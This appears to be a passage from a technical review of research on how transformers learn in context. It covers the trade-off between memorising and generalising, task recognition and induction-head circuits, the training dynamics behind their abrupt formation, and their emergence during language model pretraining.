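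When trained on up to about 64 rules, an 8-layer transformer matched the memorising predictor on those rules and did badly on new ones. With more rules, it came closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then kept the rules fixed and gave the model more prompts per rule. Models trained on about 1,000 to 16,000 rules moved away from ridge regression, as expected, since more practice on the same rules should favour memorising them. But from about 33,000 rules on, extra prompts moved the models towards ridge regression, although memorising would have given a lower training loss. They call the number of rules at which this effect reverses a task-diversity threshold. It roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32.

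A model that stores many rules imprecisely might blur them together into something like ridge regression. The researchers tested this by giving the memorising predictor blurred rules, with the amount of blur that worked best on new rules. The transformer still beat it. Storage does seem to matter, though, because a smaller model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and making that model wider or deeper raised it.

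### Four strategies for Markov chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied the question using sequences. They trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 fixed Markov chains over ten tokens, and tested them on the training chains and on new ones. Among models trained for 839 steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly once the number of training chains reached about 64. With 128 training chains, the error on new chains fell at around step 600, when an induction head formed, and later rose again, while the error on the training chains did not rise.

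A model of this task also has to choose between the token frequencies in the context and the transitions from one token to the next. Together with the choice between memorising and generalising, this gives four strategies. Suppose there are two tokens and two training chains. The sticky chain repeats the current token with probability 0.9, and the restless chain switches with probability 0.9. After the context a b a a b a, the four strategies give b these probabilities:

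| | From token frequencies | From transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | 1-Gen: 0.375 | 2-Gen: 0.60 |
| Memorising | 1-Mem: 0.50 | 2-Mem: 0.90 |

The labels come from Gibson and colleagues, and both generalising estimates use add-one smoothing. Token frequencies don't distinguish the two chains, because each chain spends half its time on each token, so 1-Mem averages their predictions. The context's transitions, four switches and one repeat, are 729 times as likely under the restless chain, so 2-Mem uses that chain's 0.9.

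Park and colleagues tested whether the models used transitions by shuffling the context, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order. They also found that a weighted mixture of the four predictors reproduced the models' outputs almost exactly. Most of their evidence was behavioural.

Gibson and colleagues repeated the experiment with sequences of 256 tokens and looked inside the models. Every model began close to 1-Gen. With few chains, the model then moved to 1-Mem and gradually on to 2-Mem. With many chains, it jumped from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. With an intermediate number, it jumped to 2-Gen and later drifted to 2-Mem.

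The attention patterns changed along with the predictions. The first layer attended broadly across the sequence under the two strategies that use frequencies, and to the previous token under the two that use transitions, 2-Gen and 2-Mem. The second layer attended as an induction head does under 2-Gen, but spread its attention over the whole sequence under 2-Mem.

### Tracing a circuit for each strategy

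To find the circuit behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues ablated the 23 connections between the transformer's embedding, attention layers, MLPs and output layer one at a time, and kept those that mattered most. They then ablated all the others at once to see whether the remaining circuit still worked. Based on this check, they added or removed one or two connections in three of the four circuits.

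The 1-Gen circuit is the simplest. The first attention layer averages over all the tokens so far, and the first MLP turns this average into logits, with almost no contribution from the current token. The 1-Mem circuit starts from the same average, but its two MLPs combine that average with the current token to retrieve the stored probabilities.

The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical induction head. It differs from the textbook version only in that its second layer's queries, keys and values come mainly from the first MLP rather than directly from the embedding and the previous-token head. Gibson and colleagues think this MLP may clean up or re-encode the pairs, and conclude that both arrangements carry out the same computation.

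In these circuits, removing any connection damaged the predictions and adding one helped little, except in 2-Mem. The researchers traced the 2-Mem circuit in a model trained on 32 chains. Circuits restricted in the same way did poorly in models trained on 64 and 128 chains, and adding connections improved them only gradually, so these models apparently rely on connections that the simple diagram leaves out.

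### The task recognition head

Gibson and colleagues call the 2-Mem circuit a task recognition head. It works in three steps, which the sticky and restless chains can illustrate:

1. **Encode.** The first attention layer copies the previous token to each position, and the first MLP converts each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector. In the example, a single number is enough, such as +1 for a switch and −1 for a repeat.
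2. **Pool.** The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. For a b a a b a, with four switches and one repeat, the average is 0.6. This average is the task vector.
3. **Decode.** The second MLP combines the task vector with the current token. A value of 0.6 points to the restless chain and the current token is a, so the output gives b a probability of about 0.9.

In symbols, with $s_i$ for the token at position $i$,

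$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n),$$

where $\lambda$ is the encoder, $\varphi_n$ the task vector and $\psi$ the decoder.

The encoder has to be nonlinear. A linear one would add a vector for the first token of each pair to a vector for the second, and the average would depend only on how often each token occurs. The sequences a a b b a and a b a b a would get the same task vector, although the token changes at every step in the second. Attention-only models have no obvious way to compute a nonlinear encoding, which is one reason Gibson and colleagues stress the role of MLPs.

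An induction head and a task recognition head both begin by recording the previous token. In the second layer, the induction head searches the context for the current token and retrieves what followed it, so its output is an answer for that token only. The task recognition head instead produces a task vector that describes the whole chain, which the decoder can combine with any current token. An induction head also needs no stored chains, whereas the decoder of a memorising model must hold a transition table for each one.

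The best evidence for this account comes from activation patching. When Gibson and colleagues took the second attention layer's output on a sequence from chain B and inserted it into a run on a sequence from chain A, the model predicted according to B's transition table. In the two-chain example, replacing 0.6 with a value from a sticky sequence would change the probability of b from about 0.9 to about 0.1. Patching also worked in the models with 64 and 128 chains, so those models have a task vector too, even though the traced circuit is incomplete for them. Linear decoders recovered the probability of each training chain from the task vectors better than they recovered the transition frequencies, which fits a circuit that identifies a chain and looks it up. Similar task vectors appear in language models, but Gibson and colleagues say nobody has yet found a circuit that builds them there.

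### What makes the induction circuit appear

To explain the sudden jump from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a version they could analyse by hand. They assumed an unlimited supply of chains, so there was nothing to memorise. No token is special in randomly drawn chains, so each table that matches tokens with tokens shrinks to a single number. The output is a weighted mixture of four predictions: the current token itself, the first layer's average, the second layer's average, and the second layer's average of the first layer's averages.

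This reduced model showed the same long plateau and sudden drop in loss. Apart from the mixing weights, training mainly changed two numbers. The first, $\delta$, sets how strongly the first layer favours the previous token. The second, $\beta$, sets how strongly the second layer matches the current token against what the first layer wrote at earlier positions. The model has an induction head when both are large, but when both are zero, attention is uniform and the model can only predict from token frequencies.

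A rough calculation suggests that training should get stuck there, since each number is useful only when the other has already grown. The loss then depends on the product $\beta\delta$, which also gives no reason for both numbers to rise instead of both falling. A more careful calculation turns up two weak pushes in the right direction:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_n}{3n}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3n}.$$

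Here $t$ is training time, $n$ is the sequence length, $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, and $I$ is a positive number that measures how strongly the next token depends on the current one.

$F_1$ measures how much more likely than chance a token is to recur two steps later. For ten tokens it is about 0.08, so a token recurs after two steps about 10.8 per cent of the time instead of 10. This excess comes from tokens that tend to repeat immediately. It makes the previous token a slightly better guess for the next one than a random earlier token, so the first layer starts attending to the previous token. The final solution doesn't use this guess, but the induction head relies on the first layer attending to the previous token.

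The push on $\beta$ arises in a similar way. Suppose b usually follows a, and the current token is a. At each earlier b, the first layer's running average contains slightly more a's than usual, because the token just before b is often a. Matching the current a against these averages therefore favours b. The effect at position $i$ shrinks like $1/i$, and summing it over the sequence gives $H_n$, which grows like $\log n$.

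Both numbers grow slowly and steadily, but the loss drops abruptly once the softmax makes their effect steep. Since $\beta$ grows faster, it determines when the drop happens. If the model predicts only the last token, the drop should come after a time proportional to $n/\log n$. By this estimate, sequences of 1,024 tokens need about 3.2 times as much training as sequences of 256.

Gibson and colleagues tested the theory by resampling the second-to-last token of each sequence, which removes the two-step recurrence but leaves the longer-range statistics unchanged. The theory predicts that $\delta$ should then grow with the square of training time instead of linearly, while $\beta$ should grow as before. Both predictions held in the reduced model. The $n/\log n$ law also held there, and in a fuller two-layer transformer without the first MLP. However, the theory assumes plain gradient descent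 and a simple treatment of position, and Gibson and colleagues report that more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings have effects it does not capture. Their main transformers used both, so the theory explains why the circuit forms suddenly but does not predict at which training step it forms in those models.

### A race between two circuits

When the induction circuit formed in the full transformer, it took about the same time regardless of the number of chains, whereas memorising takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues conclude that a race between the two processes determines the lower diversity threshold, $K_1^*$, which they estimate at about 94 chains. Below it, the models memorised without ever forming an induction head.

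Their explanation for the sharpness of this threshold treats the output as a mixture of two circuits' predictions,

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ gives the correct token a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. But $\vartheta$ also scales the updates to each circuit. When $\vartheta$ is 0.9, updates to circuit $a$ are scaled by 0.9 and those to circuit $b$ by only 0.1. A circuit with a small early lead can therefore come to dominate, even if the other would have been better in the end.

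This picture predicts that identical set-ups near the threshold will end in one of two distinct states, and 64 models trained on 94 chains from different random starting weights did so. Some formed an induction head early, and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

The researchers also shifted the threshold directly. Slowing only the learning of previous-token attention roughly doubled it. Feeding the chain's true identity into the second MLP, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold. The slowing experiment is the cleaner test because it changes only the speed of learning, not the architecture or the possible solutions. Supplying the chain's identity also means the memorising circuit no longer has to infer it, which makes the circuit more accurate as well as faster, and some of the tenfold change may come from that added accuracy.

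### A limit on storage

The upper threshold, $K_2^*$, is the number of chains beyond which the model never memorises them, however long it trains. No experiment can observe "never", so Gibson and colleagues estimated it by extrapolation. They measured the time between the appearance of the induction circuit and the point where training loss fell below the best that 2-Gen can achieve, which is impossible without some memorising. This time grew roughly as

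$$\Delta\tau \sim (K_2^* - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7{,}000.$$

The formula's diverging term is 36 times as large at 6,000 chains as at 1,000. A separate estimate came from the share of chains that a model memorises, which fell steadily above about 256 chains. A straight line through the data reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both depend on the assumed shape of a curve.

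To find out what limits storage, Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down task recognition head. Its first MLP receives pairs of neighbouring tokens directly, the network averages the results into a task vector, and the second MLP decodes it. The network has no attention and cannot form an induction head. Making the encoder deeper left the threshold almost unchanged, whereas removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut it by a factor of ten. A full transition table for ten tokens has 100 entries, and for task vectors smaller than that, the threshold grew about exponentially with the number of entries. The network therefore seems able to tell many chains apart but has trouble decoding the task vector into the right probabilities for each one.

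The same stripped-down network can also generalise. When it was trained on enough chains and had a task vector of about 100 entries or more, its predictions approached those of 2-Gen, and the decoder read transition frequencies out of the task vector. With few chains, it memorised even when the task vector had room for the full table. Whether the task recognition head memorises or generalises therefore depends on the size of the task vector and the number of training chains.

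### Why generalisation can appear and then vanish

Between the two thresholds, a model learns to handle new chains and then loses the ability, although its training data has not changed. Singh and co-workers named this pattern the transient nature of in-context learning in 2023. In Gibson and colleagues' account, the induction circuit forms first, but memorising fits the training data better. In a context of 256 tokens, each of the ten tokens occurs about 26 times, which gives the induction circuit few observations for estimating ten next-token probabilities. An ideal memorising predictor needs only about 100 tokens to identify the chain, and can then use its exact probabilities. The generalising predictor needs about 10,000 tokens to do nearly as well. Memorising therefore still lowers the training loss after the induction circuit has formed, and the slower memorising circuit eventually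 takes over.

Gibson and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting. The model rarely if ever sees the same sequence twice, so it overfits to the set of chains rather than to particular sequences. In regression, Raventós and colleagues saw the same rise and fall below their threshold. The time at which a model came closest to ridge regression grew as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of rules, so quadrupling the rules roughly doubled it.

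Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same pattern without looking at circuits. They treat training as a weighing of two hypotheses, the memorising predictor and the generalising one. The evidence is the training loss, where memorising has the advantage. Against it stands a bias towards simple solutions, and memorising is the more complex one because it has to store every task. After $t$ training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

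$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\, \Delta L \;-\; \Delta C,$$

where $\Delta L$ is the gap in loss between the two predictors, $\Delta C$ is the penalty for the extra complexity, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly evidence builds up. The model's output is then a mixture in which memorising has the share $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. Early in training the penalty dominates and the model generalises. Later the evidence outweighs it and the model memorises.

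Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$t^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would make the switch take four times as long, and halving the loss gap as well would make it take sixteen times as long. Adding tasks increases the penalty and can also shrink the gap, because a dense enough set of stored rules predicts almost as well as ridge regression. So the time to the switch should grow faster than the number of tasks, and in the experiments it mostly did. Raventós and colleagues measured slower growth, but this doesn't contradict the result, since they timed the closest approach to ridge regression and not the switch to memorising.

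Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, a classification task and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. They estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data with ordinary compression software, and fitted three parameters in each setting. The formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs, including under conditions they had not used for fitting. In regression it explained 97 per cent of the variation on average.

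They use the result to dispute the word "non-Bayesian" in Raventós and colleagues' title. Ridge regression isn't Bayes-optimal for the finite set of training rules, but it can be the rational choice for a learner that starts with a preference for simple solutions. They also found that models trained on many tasks kept drifting slowly towards memorising, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported that more training only brought such models closer to ridge regression. If the drift is real, some apparent thresholds may appear only because training stopped before the models switched to memorising.

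The formula is less informative about what happens inside the network. It gives one prediction for each combination of task count and training steps, so it can't explain why models trained on the same 94 chains split into two groups. Its complexity penalty also absorbs effects that have a more specific cause in Gibson and colleagues' account. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the MLPs, the models memorised more and the fitted penalty fell. Gibson and colleagues would also expect more memorisation from a decoder with more capacity. Changing the depth of each MLP separately would be a better test, because the decoder matters much more than the encoder in their account, while the formula doesn't distinguish the two.

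Singh and co-workers proposed another explanation in 2025, which they call strategy coopetition. In their experiments, a hybrid strategy that drew on both the weights and the context competed with in-context learning and eventually replaced it. But the two strategies shared parts of their circuits, and in-context learning emerged quickly only while the hybrid was slowly developing alongside it.

The Markov-chain results support only part of this. The 2-Gen and 2-Mem circuits share previous-token attention and the first MLP's encoding of pairs, so a model that moves from one to the other mainly has to change its second layer. But the generalising circuit can form without a memorising one, because it also forms when the supply of chains is unlimited and there is nothing to memorise. When Gibson and colleagues sped up memorising by supplying the chain's identity, generalisation required about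 ten times as many chains, whereas it should have become easier if memorising helped. The cooperation that Singh and co-workers describe may therefore depend on the task, or on which parts the competing strategies share.

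## What makes these circuits form during training?

Induction heads appear suddenly in language models, as they do in small transformers trained on Markov chains. Olsson and colleagues trained 34 transformers, most of them language models of different sizes, and examined snapshots throughout training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Before then, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in both small and large models. For the large models, this change happened within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training.

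Induction heads formed in the same window, as measured by the prefix-matching score. The loss curve also had a small bump there, where the loss briefly fell faster than it had just before. One-layer models showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

They also looked at which predictions changed in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. The models got much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys" when the name came up again. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than the timing is.

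### Do the heads cause the improvement?

Induction heads and better in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change could be the point where a model first learns to combine heads from different layers. That ability would allow induction heads to form, but it would also allow other mechanisms that might account for some of the improvement. The timing is also known less precisely for the large models, because each had only 15 snapshots.

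The constant gap after the window is also weak evidence, because the loss at the 50th token keeps falling, and staying 0.4 nats below a lower number is probably harder. The model may therefore need new mechanisms to maintain the gap. Olsson and colleagues think induction heads explain in-context learning more convincingly at the time of the phase change than at the end of training.

Olsson and colleagues tested the cause more directly by changing the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. If the improvement depends on these heads, it should then happen earlier. They blended each token's key with the key of the previous token, which had given one-layer models the improvement, and in models with two or more layers the improvement did happen earlier. This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, but the change gives every head access to the previous token, so it would also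 help any other mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, and they give the test little weight for large models.

### Why the change is sudden

Each head of an induction circuit is of little use without the other, as in Gibson and colleagues' reduced model, so gradient descent does little to improve either one at first.

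A toy calculation shows how this produces a plateau and then a drop. Suppose the output is a product of three numbers, $abc$, and the target is 1. With the loss $\frac12(1-abc)^2$, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc.$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, $a$ initially grows at a rate of about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times faster. When the three numbers grow together, their product takes about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.125 and only 1.4 more to reach 0.73. When only $a$ is left to learn, there is no plateau, and the error shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time.

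Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a version of this calculation to plan an experiment. If a circuit has several interacting parts, supplying all but one of them from the start should make the remaining part learn smoothly. Their method, which they call clamping, holds chosen activations at the values a finished circuit would produce while the rest of the network trains. Ordinary ablation and patching work on a trained network or a snapshot, so they can't test what slowed learning.

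Each training sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a picture from one of the same two classes. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so a two-layer attention-only transformer had to read them from the context. At first it learned to split its prediction between the two labels present, which gave it 50 per cent accuracy. After a plateau, the accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent.

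Eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Singh and colleagues ran the clamping experiments with only the strongest active.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer computation | Matching and copying in the second layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
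| Copying | The first layer and the matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first layer's marking of positions, the second layer's matching, and the copying of the attended label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on the first two. Researchers often use attention to the previous token as a sign of progress towards an induction head, but in the second row, supplying it perfectly from the first step made little difference on its own.

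In the same experiments, using more labels or more classes of picture delayed the phase change. With the other parts clamped, extra classes slowed matching but not copying, while extra labels did the reverse. Singh and colleagues infer that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

Removing the strongest head from the finished network lowered accuracy by only 1 per cent, because the other seven together made up for it. Those seven weaker heads were not necessary, however, since each of the eight could learn the task as the only head in its layer. A single head learned more slowly than the full set did, so the extra heads sped up learning, an effect that an ablation after training would not show.

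### What the easy strategy leaves behind

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) argues that learning to guess among the labels in the context helps the induction head to form. In its task, each sequence has eight item-label pairs, with labels drawn from a stock of 32, followed by a new item to label. A small transformer, with one attention head in each of two layers and then an MLP that picks the label, slowly learned to guess among the labels present, which raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. It then jumped to perfect accuracy.

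Reddy reduced the final circuit to three numbers. Write $\alpha$ for the strength of attention to the previous token in the first layer, $\beta$ for the strength of matching in the second, and $\gamma$ for how strongly the output layer turns an attended label into a prediction. With $N$ pairs in the context, the share of attention that goes to the correct label is

$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = \beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N}.$$

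For eight pairs, the share is 0.06 when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0. It stays at 0.06 when only $\alpha$ is raised to 5, rises to 0.10 when only $\beta$ is, and reaches 0.88 when both are. The output layer then applies its own softmax to the result, so the network has three nested softmax functions. Each makes the effect of the ones inside it steeper, and Reddy describes the result as a cliff in the loss.

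At the start, when all three numbers are 0, only $\gamma$ has any slope to follow. Its rate of improvement is

$$\frac{M-N}{M\,(2N+1)},$$

where $M$ is the total number of labels. This is 0.044 with 32 labels and eight pairs. It comes entirely from learning that the answer is one of the labels present. Once $\gamma$ has grown, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ begin to matter, and they rise quickly together.

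If the stock contains only the eight labels in the sequence, the formula gives zero, because knowing that the answer is one of the labels present no longer rules anything out. When Reddy tried this with the full network, two of six runs found the induction solution, and the other four drifted slowly towards a worse one. This is a good test because the final task is no harder and the induction circuit would solve it equally well.

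Edelman and colleagues found the opposite with Markov chains, where removing the easy strategy sped up learning. The two results may differ because guessing among the visible labels builds an output layer that the induction head needs later, while predicting from overall frequencies may not build much that the final circuit can use. Reddy suggests that language models might not need the slow phase because many use the same table for embedding and unembedding, which could align the output layer with the labels from the start.

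### Nineteen dimensions, three of which matter

Reddy chose his three numbers by hand. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) asked whether gradient descent would find the same ones. They trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer, with one head per layer, on item-label pairs, then rewrote its weights in terms of tokens and positions instead of arbitrary directions. Each resulting table had one dominant diagonal, and the tables together formed the standard two-head induction circuit.

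Muşat and colleagues simplified the model for their theoretical analysis. Items, labels and positions are random vectors of length $D$, and each layer appends its output to the stream instead of adding it, so that nothing overlaps. This model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 when $D$ is 64. They proved that training can only reach a 19-dimensional part of the weight space, whatever $D$ is.

The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way gives data that are just as likely as before, so the average gradient can't prefer any direction. Take a block of the gradient that connects items to items,

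$$G = \begin{pmatrix} g_{11} & g_{12} \\ g_{21} & g_{22} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Flipping the sign of the second coordinate changes the signs of $g_{12}$ and $g_{21}$, but the gradient must stay the same, so both are zero. Swapping the two coordinates exchanges $g_{11}$ and $g_{22}$, so they are equal. The block is therefore one number times the identity matrix. Similar arguments leave 3 numbers for the first layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output. Weights that start with this structure keep it at every step.

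The theorem assumes that all weights start at zero and that every step uses the gradient averaged over all possible data. Real training uses small random weights and a batch of examples at a time. Muşat and colleagues also trained with batches, and the final weights still had the predicted structure.

Only 3 of the 19 numbers ended up large, and they correspond to Reddy's $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the loss followed nearly the same curve and dropped slightly earlier, so the other 16 directions did not help on this task.

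The three numbers grow in a fixed order. With the attention layers untrained, the network can still output an average of the context. The correct label makes up a small part of that average, so $\gamma$ gets a signal proportional to $1/N$ and grows first. Then $\beta$ can grow, because each label retrieves a small amount of its own item even without training. That amount is also proportional to $1/N$, so the combined signal is proportional to $1/N^2$. Once $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are in place, $\alpha$ gets a strong signal and grows quickly. Muşat and colleagues proved that the total time grows as $N^2$, so twice as many pairs take about four times as long, and their simulations matched this. This proof needs more assumptions than the first one: only the three numbers can change, all the vectors are at right angles, and the query always refers to the last pair.

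Zucchet and co-workers measured a similar exponent in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025). On a recall task that an induction head can solve, the length of the plateau grew as the 2.25th power of the number of pairs and the 0.79th power of the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long.

Gibson and colleagues' law for Markov chains, $n/\log n$, grows much more slowly, probably because longer contexts contain more useful evidence in that task. In a ten-state chain, about a tenth of earlier positions hold the current state, however long the sequence is. In the recall task, only one pair is relevant, so each added pair makes it a smaller share of the context.

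### What in the data favours induction

The models of Muşat and colleagues could solve the task only by reading the context. Language model training data also contain regularities that a network can store in its weights, and storing them reduces the need for induction.

Chan and co-workers showed in 2022 that the training data strongly affect whether a transformer learns in context. They trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of handwritten characters and labels, where it could either remember each character's label or look it up in the context. The network looked labels up more often when a class tended to appear several times in the same sequence (burstiness), when there were many classes and when members of a class varied. These changes also made it worse at remembering labels, but it could do both when the classes had a skewed distribution like that of words, in which a few are very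 common and most are rare.

Reddy reproduced these effects in his two-layer network and explained them by how quickly it memorises labels compared with how quickly it learns induction. More classes take longer to memorise, and more copies in the context make induction quicker to learn. With a skewed distribution, the network memorises the common classes, while errors on the rare ones continue to push it towards learning from context. If some of the training sequences didn't contain the answer, the network always ended up storing the labels, because induction couldn't solve those sequences. It learned both methods when he also included sequences with entirely new classes.

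A follow-up by Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, quantifies two of these effects and extends the symmetry argument to a family of tasks that includes recall, n-grams and chains of several look-ups. For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, training is confined to a space of 28 dimensions. Four of these grew during training. Three make up the induction head, and the fourth lets the model predict a token's usual partner directly from its weights.

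The fourth grows first, and after that the induction head learns only from sequences that the stored partner gets wrong. Let $f_r$ be the fraction of queries that are rare tokens, with no stored partner, and $f_v$ the fraction of the remaining queries whose partner in this context differs from the usual one. The stored associations then reduce the induction head's gradient by the factor

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v.$$

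If a tenth of the queries are rare and a fifth of the others have an unusual partner, the factor is 0.28. If both fractions are 5 per cent, it is just under 0.10. Burstiness, by contrast, increases the gradient, which doubles if the relevant pair occurs twice in a long context.

The 2026 theorem shows that weights which start inside the small space remain there. It doesn't show that weights starting outside, as randomly initialised weights do, will move into it. Musat and colleagues saw randomly initialised weights approach the space in experiments, but they held fixed what each head writes to the residual stream, which an ordinary transformer has to learn.

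The starting weights can affect which circuit forms. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can build an induction head from any of three pairs of layers. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting values and found sharp borders between the ranges of values that led to each pair. A large starting value didn't always favour the pair it belonged to. In one region, a large starting value for the circuit in layers 2 and 3 seemed to hold back the one in layers 1 and 3, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 formed instead. The data and the architecture alone would therefore not be enough to predict which pair of layers forms the induction head.

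### Predicting the moment in real pretraining

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, worked with real text. They trained GPT-2-style models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences in each weight update) and the context size $C$ (the length of each sequence). They added six models from the public Pythia family, with up to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they located the point where the best prefix-matching score began to climb. A simple formula fitted the number of updates before that point:

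$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

With batches of 16 sequences and contexts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences and contexts of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Using more tokens per update reduces the number of updates needed but increases the total amount of text used.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 across 35 models. Adding model size to the formula didn't improve it. The evidence for that finding is stronger for the small models than for the large ones, because the Pythia models all used the same batch and context size. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their own models with the same learning-rate settings, so the formula's constant might change under a different training setup.

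They next asked which texts produce induction heads at all. In the sequence 7 4 9 7 4, the second 7 is an opportunity to use induction, and the second 4 shows that induction would have predicted correctly. *Frequency* is the proportion of tokens that create such an opportunity. *Reliability* is the proportion of those opportunities in which the earlier pair repeats. The researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of web data with 60 combinations of frequency and reliability, and trained a model on each.

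Heads formed only above a boundary, which Aoyama and colleagues fitted as

$$\text{reliability} \approx 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

Induction heads need a reliability of about 0.2 to form when half of all tokens are opportunities, and about 0.9 when only one token in a hundred is. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeats as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, 9 per cent of all tokens, but heads formed only in the first case. An induction head that is wrong nine times out of ten does more harm than good, so training doesn't favour forming one.

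In fully synthetic data, repetition alone wasn't enough. When each token was chosen independently of the one before, no head passed the prefix-matching test, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures detected partial copying. A skewed, word-like distribution and word categories made a difference only near the boundary. Chan and co-workers' result therefore applies more narrowly to language modelling, where skewed frequencies help only in borderline cases.

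### Where the toy theories fit, and where they don't

The toy theories explain why the heads appear abruptly in pretraining and why repetition in the text encourages them. In Muşat and colleagues' theory, formation time also doesn't depend on the width of the network, which fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding about model size. That agreement is limited, because the theory covers only one head in each of two layers, and Singh and colleagues found that extra heads speed up formation. The smallest language model in Aoyama and colleagues' study already had eight heads per layer, so adding more may not have sped up formation any further.

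The clearest mismatch between the recall tasks and pretraining is the effect of context length. Doubling the context makes formation take four or five times as many steps in the recall tasks, but about a third fewer updates in pretraining. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer context makes the right match harder to find but also supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, and in real text these two benefits outweigh the difficulty. The theory leaves out the first benefit because it assumes that every step already averages over all possible data, so a longer context can't make an update more informative. The recall tasks also score only the final answer, whereas a language model learns from its prediction at every token.

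The theory's prediction about timing also has only weak support when the amount of repetition changes. Musat and colleagues calculated that more repetition should make the induction head form sooner. Aoyama and colleagues varied the proportion of training passages that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the heads formed faster once they had started and ended up stronger. They also tended to start earlier, as the theory predicts, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance. The two measures of repetition aren't quite the same, since the theory counts copies of the relevant pair within a sequence.

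Singh and colleagues' prediction about vocabulary size remains open. Aoyama and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for natural text and 10,000 for their generated text, but for the generated text they recorded only whether heads formed, not when. Training the same model on the same text with several tokenizers would test the prediction, although changing the tokenizer also changes how often token pairs repeat.

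## Do language models use the same circuits?

Olsson and colleagues (2022) saw induction heads form in every language model they studied that had more than one layer. They hypothesized that these heads account for most in-context learning, even in large models. By in-context learning they mean that loss falls as a text goes on. An ordinary induction head completes A B … A with B, but they suggest that large models also contain heads that complete A′ B′ … A with B, where A′ and B′ only resemble A and B. In the text "The cat sleeps. Le chat", such a head would match "chat" to the earlier "cat", attend to "sleeps", the word after "cat", and predict the French word "dort".

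### Evidence from removing heads

Olsson and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from ablation. They removed attention heads more than 50,000 times across the study. In small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The evidence is less complete for small models with MLPs, where MLPs and attention layers may produce some in-context learning together. They did no ablations on their full-scale models.

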